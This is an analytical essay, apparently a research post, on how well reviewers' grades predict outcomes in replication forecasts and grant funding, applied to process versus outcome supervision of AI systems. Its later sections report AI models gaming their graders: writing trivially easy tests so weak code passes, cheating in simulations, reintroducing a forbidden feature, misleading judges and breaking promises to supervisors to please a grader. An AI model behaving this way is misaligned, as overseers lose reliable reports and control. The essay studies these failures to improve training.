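Forecasters' knowledge of the **base rate**, the share of findings that usually replicate, can't explain the gap, because raising or lowering every forecast by the same amount leaves the AUC unchanged. Forecasters also don't use base rates especially well. The markets overestimated the share of successes by 13 or 14 points in both the pooled data and the 28-study test. The COVID-19 study cites a worse case, in which experts judged five replications of cancer experiments on mice. None succeeded, and the experts had predicted this correctly only 30% of the time.

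Pooling more judgements helps, but not enough to make reviewers' scores predict results well. A market combines the judgements of dozens of people, while about three reviewers read a grant application closely. If the average of three reviewers' scores has a reliability of 0.56, averaging an unlimited number of reviewers would raise a correlation of 0.09 with results to about 0.12, and the AUC from 0.54 to about 0.55. The MIT mentoring service pooled the opinions of more than 100 experts on each venture, and their interest still correlated only about 0.09 with success.

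The restricted range of funded grants matters more. The NIH figure comes from applications in the top 20 percentiles. The rough corrections for range restriction gave correlations of 0.19 to 0.41 for all applicants, which correspond to AUCs of about 0.59 to 0.69. That would close between a quarter and two-thirds of the gap with SCORE's 0.76. However, the replication forecasts also come from a restricted sample, since almost all the findings had passed peer review and all were statistically significant. A fair comparison would correct both figures.

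Replications also have clearer outcomes than grants. The forecasters knew the exact test in advance, and their forecasts didn't affect who received the money to run it. The citations a grant produces depend on what thousands of other scientists do over several years. The four projects that Gordon and colleagues pooled offer some evidence that clearer outcomes are easier to forecast. Two of the projects used samples large enough to have a 90% chance of detecting an effect of the size originally reported. But if the true effect is half that size, such a study will miss it almost two times in three. The rank correlations between market prices and outcomes were 0.30 and 0.42 in these two projects, and 0.76 and 0.84 in the other two, which used much larger samples. The projects also differed in their fields and forecasters, so sample size may not fully explain the difference.

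The best-supported explanation is that the forecasters could see the results of an earlier test of the same claim. Sorting the 103 findings by a single p-value each was as accurate as using the markets, laypeople predicted better when told how strong the evidence was, and traders in the COVID-19 study didn't improve on prices based on p-values. A grant reviewer has nothing comparable, because the application describes an experiment nobody has run, and any preliminary data rarely test the main claim.

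Forecasters also lose their advantage when the earlier evidence is less relevant. The COVID-19 study describes a project that asked experts to predict the results of 22 tests of established theories in new settings. Both a survey and a prediction market were right only half the time. AI researchers did about as well, at 49%, when they guessed which of two research ideas would work. In both cases people had a clear question and pooled their answers, but they had no previous result for the same test.

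A funder could measure how much the question matters by asking half of its reviewers for the usual mark and half for a probability, such as the chance that a project's main experiment will give the predicted result. Both groups would read the same applications, so any difference in how well they predicted the results would come from the question.

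## Working out what a correlation is worth

Suppose a funder can pay for 100 of 1,000 proposals, and reviewers' grades correlate at 0.3 with how the projects would turn out. That correlation is near the middle of the rough estimates for all NIH applicants (0.19 to 0.41). Whether the grades are worth having depends on how much better the 100 proposals with the highest grades would do than 100 drawn at random, and on what the review costs.

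### Regression to the mean and the selection formula

A correlation, r, is easier to interpret when grades and results are both measured in standard deviations from their averages. If results rise with grades in a straight line, a proposal with grade z has an expected result of r × z. At an r of 0.3, a proposal graded two standard deviations above average should turn out only 0.6 standard deviations above average.

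This is **regression to the mean**. A proposal with an exceptional grade is usually good, but it has usually also had some luck, such as generous reviewers, and the luck doesn't carry over to the project. Likewise, a proposal graded two standard deviations below average should turn out only 0.6 below. These are averages, and about one in four of the proposals graded two standard deviations above average will still do worse than the average project. Some disappointment with the top-graded proposals is therefore normal even when everyone has worked well, though a funder may blame the teams.

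Averaging r × z over all the chosen proposals gives the **selection formula**:

$$\text{expected gain} = r \times \text{mean standardised grade of those chosen}$$

If grades follow a bell curve, the top tenth average 1.755 standard deviations above the mean, according to Groen Kennisnet's *From selected proportion to selection intensity*. Multiplying that by the correlation of 0.3 gives 0.53, so the funder's 100 projects should do 0.53 standard deviations better than 100 chosen at random.

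The gain is proportional to r. A grader whose scores have a correlation of 0.3 with results therefore provides 30% of the gain that a perfect grader would, even though that correlation accounts for only 9% of the variance in results (r²).

### Restating the gain as a success rate

Many funders would rather know how many projects will succeed. In 1939 the psychologists H. C. Taylor and J. T. Russell published tables that answer this question for employers choosing staff. The **Taylor–Russell tables** need three numbers: the share of all candidates who would succeed, the share chosen, and r. Suppose a fifth of the 1,000 proposals would succeed if somebody carried them out. The same calculation then gives these results for the top tenth:

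| Correlation | Average gain (standard deviations) | Successes among 100 grants | Expected result of a proposal graded 2 above average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 20 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.18 | 25 | 0.2 |
| 0.3 | 0.53 | 37 | 0.6 |
| 0.5 | 0.88 | 51 | 1.0 |

At a correlation of 0.3, grading nearly doubles the number of successes, but 63 of the 100 grants still fail. By the same calculation, a funder who wanted half its grants to succeed would need a correlation of about 0.48.

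The share that would succeed anyway makes a large difference to the success rate. When that share is 5%, choosing the top tenth at an r of 0.1 gives a success rate of 7%, according to O'Reilly's *The Taylor-Russell Tables*. When it is 50%, choosing the top fifth at an r of 0.35 gives 70%, in an example from personnelSelectionUtility's *Taylor-Russell and the Thomas-Owen-Gunst multivariate extension*, a guide to a software package. The guide warns that these figures assume bell curves, and recommends trying other distributions when the data are skewed.

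### Counting the cost of review

A lottery is free to run, so grading has to earn back its cost. Pollitt, in *The costs and benefits of research grant funding peer review*, surveyed people involved in applications to two British research councils. The average application asked for about £849,000 and took up £24,445 worth of people's time. Applicants bore 89% of that cost, reviewers 7% and panel members 4%. (Only 11% of those surveyed replied, so the figures are approximate.)

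If the funder in the example has the same costs, reviewers and panel members spend about £2,700 worth of time on each application. With ten applications for every grant, that is £27,000 per grant, or about 3% of its value. The gain of 0.53 standard deviations covers this if one standard deviation of results is worth at least £51,000. At an r of 0.1, a standard deviation would have to be worth £154,000, which is still less than a fifth of a grant's value. Even weak grading is therefore probably worth the reviewers' time.

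Including applicants' time brings the cost of review to about £244,000 per grant. If a lottery could save applicants all that time, one standard deviation of results would have to be worth more than £460,000, over half the value of a grant, for review at an r of 0.3 to justify its cost. At an r of 0.1, it would have to be worth £1.4 million. A lottery that still requires full proposals therefore saves little, but one that doesn't may save a great deal. The saving would be smaller in practice, because some of the time spent on an application goes into designing the research, which a winning team has to do anyway.

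### The case for partial lotteries

Few people want to give out grants entirely at random. In a **partial lottery**, reviewers remove the weak proposals and the funder draws lots among the rest. Fang and Casadevall (2016) proposed this for NIH in *Research Funding*. If the agency could fund 10% of applications, reviewers would pick the top 20–30% and a computer would choose among them. Panels would no longer meet to argue over rankings. Good proposals that lost could enter the next draw four months later, so applicants wouldn't need to rewrite them.

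The selection formula shows how much of the gain from funding the top tenth a random draw would keep. The mean grade is 1.40 for the top fifth and 1.755 for the top tenth, so funding a random half of the top fifth keeps 1.40 / 1.755, or 80%, of the gain. Funding a random third of the top 30% keeps 66%. These percentages are the same for any r. In the example, a draw from the top fifth lowers the gain from 0.53 to 0.42 standard deviations.

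The true loss from using a lottery could be smaller or larger, because the formula assumes that grades are equally informative throughout the range. The loss would be close to zero if Fang and colleagues are right that scores can't separate grants between the 3rd and 20th percentiles, but it would be larger if scores predict most at the very top, as Li and Agha found.

Supporters of a draw expect benefits that the formula leaves out. A draw can't favour famous applicants or familiar ideas, although reviewers still can when they decide who enters it. A draw may also reduce the effort of applying. The University of Washington (2019) describes an economic model by Gross and Bergstrom in which applicants spend less time perfecting their proposals, because the standard is lower and the reward for meeting it is smaller.

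### Objections to drawing lots

Goldberg, Fanti and Shah (2025) make the main technical objection to lotteries in *A Principled Approach to Randomized Selection under Uncertainty*. They prove that if a funder knows how likely each proposal is to be good, given its reviews, some fixed choice always does at least as well on average as a lottery. A lottery's expected value is an average over all the sets of proposals it might pick, and an average can't be higher than the highest value in it. Uncertainty alone is therefore no reason to draw lots, even when one proposal is only slightly more likely to be good than another.

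Goldberg and colleagues do see a reason to randomise when the funder can't put probabilities on the reviewers' errors and wants to guard against the worst case. They also point out that a plain draw among all proposals above a threshold can reject a clearly stronger proposal and fund a clearly weaker one. The Swiss National Science Foundation limits this risk by estimating a margin of uncertainty around each proposal's rank and drawing lots only among proposals whose margins include the funding line (Heyard, Ott and colleagues, 2021, *Rethinking the Funding Line at the Swiss National Science Foundation*).

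Wang (2026), in *Funding the runners-up beats a golden ticket*, measured what a lottery would lose, using 10,625 papers that the ICLR conference rejected. Suppose the conference had accepted 10% more papers each year. If it had taken the rejected papers with the best average scores, their citations would have ranked 6.6 percentile points higher than those of papers drawn at random. By the selection formula, an r of only about 0.13 would produce that gain. Wang's lottery drew from all the rejected papers, including the worst, so a draw among good proposals should lose less. (About 30% of the papers had no citation record that Wang could find.)

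Wang also tested the idea behind the "golden ticket", which lets one enthusiastic reviewer save a proposal that the others would reject. Choosing papers with one unusually high score worked no better than a lottery once Wang adjusted for the average score. Real reviewers might use a golden ticket better than this test suggests, since they could act on things their scores don't show.

### What funders have reported

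The Volkswagen Foundation in Germany tried a partial lottery from 2017 in a programme for risky ideas. A jury chose the best 15 to 20 proposals from a shortlist of 80 to 120, then the foundation drew the same number from a drum containing all the proposals the jury considered fundable. Knoke's article for the foundation, *Everyone is equal in the lottery drum*, reports that 60% of the projects in each group led to publications. The share of grants going to women rose from one in six to one in four. According to DORA's *Insights on Partial Randomization in Research Funding* (2025), no applicants complained.

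The equal publication rates are weak evidence that the jury's choices added nothing. The programme funded only 183 projects, including those from before the lottery. If the jury's judgements correlated with results at r = 0.1, its picks should have done about 0.15 standard deviations better than the lottery's. A difference that small would usually go undetected in groups of this size.

The British Academy awards grants of up to £10,000 by a draw among applicants who pass a quality threshold, which about half do. Times Higher Education's *Grants awarded by lottery popular with minority, junior scholars* (2025) reports that the share of winners who are not white rose from 19% to 34%. Applications rose by 32% in the first two rounds, so the scheme may have reached people who wouldn't have applied before. But more applications mean more writing and reviewing, which could cancel out any time saved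 on each one.

Another German funder, the Foundation for Innovation in Higher Education, held a lottery before peer review. In 2024 it received 6,033 short outlines and invited full proposals for 500 of them, drawn at random. Reviewers then chose 152 of the 461 full proposals submitted. Luebber, Krach and colleagues (2025), in *Lottery before peer review is associated with increased female representation*, estimate that this process cost €4.2 million in people's time, compared with €13.1 million for ordinary review, a saving of about €59,000 per funded project.

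But the lottery left reviewers much less choice. They funded a third of the full proposals, whereas ordinary review, going by Luebber and colleagues' figures, would have funded about 4% of some 4,200. At an r of 0.3, having less choice halves the expected gain, from 0.66 to 0.33 standard deviations. Ordinary review would be worth its extra cost only if one standard deviation of results were worth more than about €180,000, roughly half the average grant. At an r of 0.1, it would have to be worth over €500,000, more than the grant itself. For a funder whose reviewers predict results that weakly, holding the lottery first looks worthwhile.

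Among applicants, 50% preferred the lottery and 48% ordinary review, and most expected ordinary review to fund better projects. Krach acknowledges in Times Higher Education's *Adding lottery to funding process ‘improves women’s success rates’* (2025) that people often worry about losing "genius ideas" in the draw. The worry is justified, because if r is 0.3, ordinary review would fund about 15% of the best 1% of ideas and the lottery-first scheme about 5%. Ordinary review would still miss most of those ideas, though.

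### When a few successes hold most of the value

Weak grading can be very valuable in fields where the best projects are worth many times more than the rest. In venture capital, Kerr and colleagues estimate that about 6% of American start-ups produced half of the total return. Suppose the value of the funder's 1,000 proposals is equally uneven, and that grades correlate at 0.3 with the logarithm of a project's value. If grades and the logarithm of value both follow bell curves, the tenth of proposals with the highest grades will be worth about 2.1 times as much on average as a random tenth. With a correlation of only 0.1, they would still be worth 30% more than a random tenth.

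Correlations are harder to interpret in such fields. The same grades would correlate at only about 0.15 with value in pounds, because a few huge successes largely determine that figure. Someone who used the raw values would therefore think the grader was half as good.

A small funder's results could also differ widely from the average. About 14% of the projects in the top-graded tenth would belong to the most valuable 6% of all projects. A funder who backed ten projects from that tenth would have roughly a one in five chance of missing the most valuable 6% entirely, while a funder who chose ten at random would miss them more than half the time. With 100 grants, either funder would almost certainly back at least one.

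All this assumes that grades predict the greatest successes as well as they predict ordinary differences, which may be wrong. For example, the scores from the venture fund that Kerr and colleagues studied didn't separate its most successful investments from its failures. Wang's citation percentiles can't settle this for research papers, because a paper that changes its field ranks barely higher than one that is merely very popular.

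The question graders are asked also matters. A safe project with a 90% chance of being worth £1 million is worth £0.9 million on average, while a long shot with a 5% chance of being worth £50 million is worth £2.5 million. A grader asked which is more likely to succeed will correctly choose the safe one, and a funder who follows that advice will get the project that is worth less on average.

Some funders therefore want more varied results as well as a better average. The Austrian Science Fund's 1000 Ideas programme looks for risky projects and draws lots among those its jury considers fundable. Vingre reports in *Funding high-risk research* that citations of the funded projects varied more than those of the fund's ordinary projects, and that about a quarter of the winners said they had missed their original aims. The wider spread may be due to the programme's preference for risky ideas rather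 than to the lottery.

### Many early grades or one late result

A funder that doubts its grades can collect more of them now or wait for results. To compare the two, treat each as a noisy measurement of a project's true value. A signal that correlates with true value at r carries this much information:

$$\text{information} = \frac{r^2}{1 - r^2}$$

The top of the fraction is the share of the signal's variance that comes from true value, and the bottom is the share that comes from error. When errors are independent, the information from separate signals adds up. A grade with an r of 0.3 provides 0.09 / 0.91, or 0.099. A good outcome measure, with an r of 0.8, provides 0.64 / 0.36, or 1.78, so it would take about 18 grades to match one outcome measure. If each grade had an r of 0.5, it would take about five, and if each had an r of 0.1, about 176.

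Eighteen opinions this month may well be better than one result in five years, but this calculation fails if the graders share a bias. If two graders' marks each had a correlation of 0.3 with true value and their errors were independent, their marks would correlate with each other at only 0.3 × 0.3, or 0.09. Reviewers' actual agreement is often nearer 0.30. Some of the extra agreement could reflect real merits that the outcome measure misses, but if all of it is shared bias, then true value accounts for 9% of the variance in one grader's marks, the shared bias for 21%, and the grader's own errors for 70%. Averaging reduces only the graders' own errors.

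| Graders averaged | Correlation with true value, independent errors | Correlation with true value, shared bias |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 3 | 0.48 | 0.41 |
| 18 | 0.80 | 0.52 |
| Very many | 1.00 | 0.55 |

Because the graders share a bias, 18 grades give only as much information as about four independent ones. Even an unlimited number of grades would give less than a quarter as much information as the single result, so a funder in this position can't replace results by buying more grades.

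## What the evidence implies for people who grade AI reasoning

A funder's grades affect which proposals get money but not what the proposals say. When a developer trains an AI system on grades, the grades change the plans themselves, because the system learns to write more of whatever earned good grades. Grades that predict results poorly can therefore do more damage in training than in a funding round, although the developer may have nothing better to use when results take years.

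### The case for grading the steps

Stuhlmüller and Byun (2022) argue for process supervision in an essay for Ought, the organisation that developed the AI research assistant Elicit. They point out that developers can easily collect results for tasks with quick effects, such as keeping people watching videos, but that results are hard or impossible to collect for tasks such as forecasting a vaccine's long-term consequences or choosing a government policy. If developers can train only on results, AI will improve more at the first kind of task than at the second. Stuhlmüller and Byun also expect that capable systems trained on a measure of success will eventually find ways to raise the measure without doing what people wanted.

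One proposal is to break a long task into short steps that people can judge separately. For example, a system reviewing the evidence on iron supplements could check whether each study was a randomised trial and whether its participants resembled the person asking. A system that advises businesses would learn to choose actions that look good to a supervisor who has examined them closely, with the help of AI tools, before they are carried out.

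Stuhlmüller and Byun compare this to the James Webb Space Telescope, which engineers trusted without having seen a similar telescope succeed, because they understood its parts and deployment plan. But engineers can test many of a telescope's parts on the ground, while few parts of a business strategy can be tested in advance.

MONA, the training method from Farquhar and colleagues, relies on an overseer's approval of each action. Ordinary reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded behaviour more common, also credits an action with later rewards.

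In one experiment, a language model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. An AI grader checked whether each test was correct, but not whether the tests covered the whole problem. Ordinary training taught the model to write correct but very easy tests, sometimes all with the same answer, so that poor code could pass. Its measured score was high, but its code did badly on a separate set of good tests. The model trained with MONA had a lower measured score but wrote better code. Training on incomplete approval of each step therefore worked better than training on a measured result that the model could influence.

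### Weak graders and slow results

Farquhar and colleagues illustrate the drawback of relying on graders' foresight with a move that AlphaGo, a Go-playing program, made against Lee Sedol. Top players first thought the move was a blunder and only later understood that it was brilliant. If AlphaGo had been trained on graders' approval of each move, it would have learned to avoid this one. AlphaGo could learn such moves because a game of Go ends quickly and the rules make clear who won.

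Stuhlmüller and Byun accept that training on results has usually outperformed other approaches in machine learning. In image recognition and language processing, systems trained this way replaced more structured ones, which now do much worse on standard tests. A reader of Ought's essay objected that developers of process-based systems would face strong pressure to train on results anyway.

The selection formula gives a rough idea of how much less a system would improve if it were trained on weak graders' marks instead of a good outcome measure. Suppose the system writes ten plans for each task, and training makes its future plans as good on average as the one with the highest mark. The highest of ten marks is, on average, about 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. Graders whose marks correlate at 0.1 with true success would therefore improve the plans by 0.15 standard deviations in each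 round of training. An outcome measure with a correlation of 0.8 would improve them by 1.23, eight times as much.

If results take five years, developers can complete only one round of outcome supervision in that time. Graders whose scores have a correlation of 0.1 with results would catch up after eight rounds, and graders with a correlation of 0.3 after three. Developers can grade a new batch of plans in days or weeks, and they will probably have replaced the system before its first results arrive. Frequent grading can make up for weak correlations, as long as the graders' errors aren't in the same direction every round.

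Developers can also combine measured results with approval. In one version of MONA, the system learns from the measured results of its next few steps and from approval for everything later. Farquhar and colleagues tried this in a simple simulated world where an agent pushes boxes into a hole. When approval was noisy, the agent needed to learn from results further ahead to do well, but this also made it more likely to cheat. Even with very noisy approval, some settings gave good performance without cheating.

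### Why better forecasts are not always safer

If graders predict results poorly, a developer might ask them to forecast a defined outcome, or use a prediction market instead. People who forecast whether studies would replicate did well on questions like these, but Farquhar and colleagues warn that delegating approval to a market can bring cheating back.

The researchers tested a similar problem with loan applications. A model had to rewrite each application without the applicant's nationality, then decide on the loan from the rewritten version. In the made-up data, nationality predicted the correct decision perfectly, so a model that cheated would score better. With MONA, nationality had no effect on the model's decisions. The researchers then based approval on the decision a fixed copy of the model made from each rewritten application. The model soon learned to let nationality influence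 the decision again.

A prediction market could cause the same problem without anyone running the plan. Traders who noticed that a plan would score well by cheating would correctly forecast a high score, and the developer would then reward the plan. The forecast would accurately predict the measured score but would be a poor guide to whether the plan did what the developer wanted. A grader who judges whether a plan makes sense may predict the score less well, but their judgements may be safer to train on.

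MONA doesn't rule out teaching graders with past results, as long as those results come from other people's plans rather than the system's own actions.

### What happened in mathematics

In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, DeepMind researchers led by Jonathan Uesato made the first thorough comparison of process and outcome supervision for language models, using primary-school word problems. They trained some models only on whether their final answers were right, and others on full solutions written by people. Each model attempted every problem 96 times. The researchers then took either the most common answer or one selected using a second model, trained to predict which solutions would reach the right answer.

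| Trained on | How researchers chose the answer | Wrong final answers | Right answers with a faulty step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answers | Most common | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Full solutions | Most common | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Final answers | Second model | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Full solutions | Second model | 14.8% | 4.4% |

Training on final answers produced nearly as many right answers and required much less human writing, but more of those answers came from bad reasoning. One solution included the claim that "there are 2 days in a day" and still reached the correct answer.

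The second model was trained only on whether final answers were right. Yet its scores for individual steps agreed with people's labels of those steps 85% of the time, and with whether the final answer was right 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that the model found it easier to recognise a good step than to work out the answer. They warn that the result may not hold outside mathematics.

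Process supervision had a clearer advantage in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, a paper by Hunter Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI. People labelled 800,000 steps in solutions to harder problems as positive, negative or neutral, and the researchers trained a grading model on these labels. When the model chose among many attempts at each of 500 test problems, its choice was right 78.2% of the time. On recent exam questions in mathematics, physics and chemistry, its choice was right 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for a grading model trained on final answers and 61.3% for choosing the most common answer.

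The two grading models were trained on different sets of solutions, which made the comparison less fair. Lightman and colleagues therefore ran smaller experiments in which only the type of label differed and a large grading model, instead of people, supplied the labels. Step labels still gave clearly better results.

So in mathematics, judgements of individual steps can predict the final result very well. However, Lightman and colleagues used their grading models only to choose between finished solutions. They did not train the system that wrote the solutions to earn higher grades. Such training could have taught it to exploit the grading models' mistakes.

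Both studies are now dated, since newer models far surpass the ones they used. Researchers have since looked for ways to label steps with less human work. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes one method, Math-Shepherd, which has a model finish a partial solution many times and scores the latest step by the share of attempts that reach the right answer. *Correct Answers from Sound Reasoning* (2026) instead uses software to check each claim in a solution against known rules or a solver's output, without an AI judge.

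Such checks are preferable partly because learned graders make mistakes that a system can exploit. *VeriGate* (2026) warns that systems trained directly on a step grader's scores can raise those scores without reasoning any better.

### Why a plan is harder to grade than a proof

If every step in a calculation is correct, the answer is correct too. Lightman and colleagues' grading model relies on this when it scores a solution by multiplying the probabilities that each step is correct. If a solution has ten steps and each is 95% likely to be correct, its score is about 60%. The same method wouldn't give a business plan's chance of success, because the plan can fail even if every step is sensible, for example because a competitor moves first.

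A bad step in mathematics usually makes a wrong answer more likely, but Uesato and colleagues point out that bad behaviour in other domains can improve the measured result. For example, an assistant that manipulates its users may get better satisfaction ratings.

The newer ways of labelling steps don't transfer easily to plans either. To label the third step of a five-year policy with Math-Shepherd's method, a government would have to carry out the rest of the policy many times from that step. It could simulate the policy instead, but the labels would be only as good as the simulation. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) notes that when AI systems carry out tasks on their own, it is often unclear whether a single action was correct, so researchers have to estimate this from eventual results. Waiting for those results brings back the delay that process supervision was meant to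 avoid. Farquhar and colleagues exclude labels like Math-Shepherd's from MONA because such labels depend on what happens after the action.

Lightman and colleagues saved effort by showing people convincing solutions with wrong answers, which were most likely to reveal the grading model's mistakes. In a smaller experiment, choosing examples this way made labelling about 2.6 times as efficient. Plans can't be chosen this way until their results arrive, because nobody can tell before then which convincing plans will fail.

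Research ideas are a closer comparison than algebra. Experts saw an advantage in AI-written ideas, but it disappeared once researchers carried the ideas out.

### What carries over from human work

Disagreement between graders limits how well their judgements can predict results, whether a person or an AI wrote the plan. People disagree even about primary-school arithmetic. At least one of two raters found a faulty step in 18% of the right answers from Uesato and colleagues' model trained on full solutions, but both raters did in only 4.8%.

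Averaging several graders' marks should still help if the graders make different mistakes. Suppose five people's marks each correlate at 0.30 with one another and at 0.30 with outcomes. Their average will correlate with outcomes at about 0.45. Five copies of one AI model might make much the same mistakes. If their marks also correlate at 0.30 with outcomes but at 0.90 with one another, their average will reach only 0.31. A developer could cheaply collect thousands of grades from such a model and predict outcomes little better than with one.

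Graders will probably also do best on claims they can check, as the Canadian analysts did when an invention had an obvious technical flaw. AI tools could help by running code, looking up sources or finding similar cases. They would help less with a claim about how customers will behave next year. An AI assistant that tends to miss the same problems as the planner could also make a human grader more confident in a bad plan.

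Other parts of the human evidence are less relevant to AI systems because people wrote the plans that were studied. People who write careful plans may also carry them out carefully, so good writing can be a sign of a good project. Fluency is a weaker sign in an AI system's plan because the system can write fluently about almost anything. An applicant's record often predicted results better than reviewers' scores did. Graders could use an AI system's record, but it wouldn't help them choose between two plans from the same system.

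Training often depends on choosing between similar attempts. In GRPO, a common training method, a system makes several attempts at the same task and learns from how their rewards compare. These attempts probably differ less than proposals from a thousand applicants do. NIH reviewers' agreement disappeared when only the best applications remained, and graders may have similar trouble distinguishing between ten attempts by one system.

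A system trained on many grades can learn even from a weak signal, but it also learns any bias the graders share. Lightman and colleagues collected 800,000 step labels for a single research project. By comparison, Li and Agha's study of NIH covered about 137,000 grants.

### How training can turn a useful grade into a harmful one

A simple example shows how much damage a shared bias can do. Suppose plans differ in two ways, soundness and persuasiveness, which are unrelated and each have a standard deviation of 1. Graders reward both, but persuasiveness makes the outcome worse, perhaps because people don't prepare for the risks that a persuasive plan plays down:

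$$\text{grade} = 0.6 \times \text{soundness} + 0.8 \times \text{persuasiveness}$$

$$\text{outcome} = \text{soundness} - 0.5 \times \text{persuasiveness}$$

Multiplying the two weights for each feature and adding the results gives 0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × (−0.5) = 0.2. Dividing this by the standard deviations of the grade (1) and the outcome (√1.25, or 1.12) gives a correlation of 0.18, about twice the figure for funded NIH grants. A funder who used these grades to choose the top tenth of finished plans would improve the average outcome by about 0.31 standard deviations.

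Now suppose a developer trains a system to earn higher grades. Some features are easier for training to change than others, which we can treat as a cost that rises with the square of the change. Let persuasiveness be four times cheaper to raise than soundness. If training raises soundness by x and persuasiveness by y, it will look for the largest value of

$$0.6x + 0.8y - \frac{x^2}{2} - \frac{y^2}{8}$$

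The best value of x is 0.6, where a little more soundness would add as much to the cost as to the grade. For persuasiveness, the same condition is y/4 = 0.8, so the best value of y is 3.2. The grade rises by 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 3.2, or about 2.9. The outcome changes by 0.6 − 0.5 × 3.2, or −1.0.

The result depends on how cheap persuasiveness is compared with soundness.

| How many times cheaper persuasiveness is | Change in soundness | Change in persuasiveness | Change in grade | Change in outcome |
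|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same cost | +0.6 | +0.8 | +1.0 | +0.2 |
| 1.5 | +0.6 | +1.2 | +1.3 | 0 |
| 2 | +0.6 | +1.6 | +1.6 | −0.2 |
| 4 | +0.6 | +3.2 | +2.9 | −1.0 |

The graders and their correlation with outcomes before training are the same in every row. Training on their grades helps when the two features are equally easy to change, and does harm once persuasiveness is more than 1.5 times easier to change than the other feature.

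The damage can be hard to notice. If training changes every plan by the same amount, grades and outcomes still correlate at 0.18 among the new plans, because changes in the average don't affect a correlation. A developer who checked only those plans would think the grades were as useful as ever. But in an equal mix of old and new plans, the correlation is about −0.24.

Random errors are much less harmful. A second set of graders might give marks that also correlate at 0.18 with the outcome, but with mistakes unrelated to either feature. Their marks would be 0.16 × soundness − 0.08 × persuasiveness, plus noise. If persuasiveness is still four times as easy to change, training on these marks would raise soundness by 0.16 and lower persuasiveness by 0.32, improving the outcome by 0.32. Two sets of graders can therefore predict outcomes equally well before training and have opposite effects when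 a developer trains on their marks.

The numbers are invented, and real training changes many features at once. The harm also depends on assuming that persuasiveness makes outcomes worse. If it had no effect, training would still improve the outcome by 0.6, though the grade would rise nearly five times as much. The same problem can affect outcome supervision when a system can raise the measured result with little effort, as the model did by writing easy tests for its own code.

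*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) tested part of this mechanism with a simple simulated learner. The learner's actions had a second trait besides quality, but the researchers rewarded only quality. The second trait became more common when it was positively correlated with quality and rarer when the correlation was negative. It couldn't spread if none of the available actions had it. Training can therefore spread a feature that graders never meant to reward if it sometimes appears alongside what they do reward.

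MONA doesn't solve this problem, because a system can still earn approval for a single step that only looks good, and a long strategy submitted all at once counts as a single step. Farquhar and colleagues advise developers to make each step small enough for overseers to judge accurately. They also warn that letting a system explain why a step is a good idea may make this kind of cheating more likely. Other researchers have found that training on human feedback can teach language models to mislead the people who judge them.

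### Models that follow their graders

A system could also learn to work out what its grader wants, which would earn it good grades whatever the grader's biases. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) call this **reward-seeking** in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, and measure it by how much a model's behaviour changes when its beliefs about the grader change.

This is hard to see in ordinary tests, because a model that follows its grader's preferences and one that follows its developer's behave alike whenever those preferences match. The researchers therefore made the preferences conflict. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 from early and late in a training run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training, and trained two copies of each version on thousands of invented articles, memos and other documents. In one copy's documents, the grader rewarded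 finishing the task while OpenAI's leaders preferred honesty, and in the other's, the grader rewarded honesty while the leaders preferred finishing the task.

Each copy then faced a coding task that it could complete only by breaking a promise to a supervisor. The table shows how often each copy broke the promise.

| Version of o3 | Grader said to reward finishing | Grader said to reward honesty | Difference |
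|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version followed the grader much more closely, even though this went against what it had learned about OpenAI's leaders. The trend was similar but less uniform for harmless choices of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, later versions sided more with the grader against users or developers. Their choices changed comparatively little when the conflict was between two other authorities, so they weren't simply more influenced by whatever they had read.

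Højmark and colleagues found that an open OpenAI model shifted its behaviour towards the grader's preference by 33 percentage points on average, while a version trained to cheat on tests shifted by 86 points.

These experiments don't involve plans whose results arrive late, but reward-seeking would make it more dangerous to rely on grades that predict the results of such plans poorly. A model that learns to follow its graders may do what they expect to work, even when it has evidence that something else would work better. Changing the rubric would change its behaviour without making it aim for good results. Training it on a wider range of tasks might not help either, because a model that correctly predicts what each grader will reward will score well on all of them.

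*Physics of RL*, a mathematical toy model, suggests that more varied training could make reward-seeking more likely, because working out what the grader rewards can earn reward on every kind of task, while a narrow habit earns it on only one. Toy models can't show how strong this effect is in practice. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a way to measure which training pressures make a trait more common, and tests it on several real training set-ups.

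The o3 result may not apply to every model. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 4 December 2026) reports an attempt to repeat the experiment with Olmo 3, an open model whose developers had published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, but the effect did not appear. Both results could be right because the two models were trained differently, so a developer would have to test its own model to find out whether it follows its graders.

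## Checking an AI grading scheme when results come late

To find out whether its graders predict results, a developer can record their grades, carry out a sample of the plans and wait for the outcomes. It has to prepare before the first plan starts, because graders can't give an honest forecast once they know the result, and nobody can say later how an untried plan would have turned out.

### Fix the outcome and record the grades

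Before grading begins, the developer writes down what will count as success, who will measure it and when. For a plan to shorten a hospital's waiting lists, success might mean that the median wait is at least 10% shorter after 18 months, according to the hospital's records. The definition should also cover plans that a team abandons halfway, for example by counting them as failures.

Each grader then works alone and gives both the usual mark and a probability of success. The check has to include the marks because training uses them. The probabilities show whether the graders are overconfident. The developer stores both with the date, the rubric and the version of the AI system that wrote the plan.

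If two people judging the same finished plan disagree about whether it succeeded, the definition of success is too vague. The developer can catch this early by testing the definition on old plans. The US intelligence office that checked analysts' accuracy classed 45% of judgements as unclear, and a developer who has to discard that many results needs almost twice as many plans.

The closest precedent for this procedure is a **decision market**, a prediction market whose prices determine what researchers will test. Holzmeister, Johannesson and colleagues ran one on 41 social-science experiments published in the journal PNAS between 2015 and 2018 (*Examining the replicability of online experiments selected by a decision market*). Before collecting any forecasts, they published a plan for each possible replication, including the test that would decide whether it had succeeded. Then 162 social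 scientists estimated each finding's chance of replicating and traded on the findings for two weeks. The team tried to replicate the 12 findings with the highest final prices, the 12 with the lowest, and two others.

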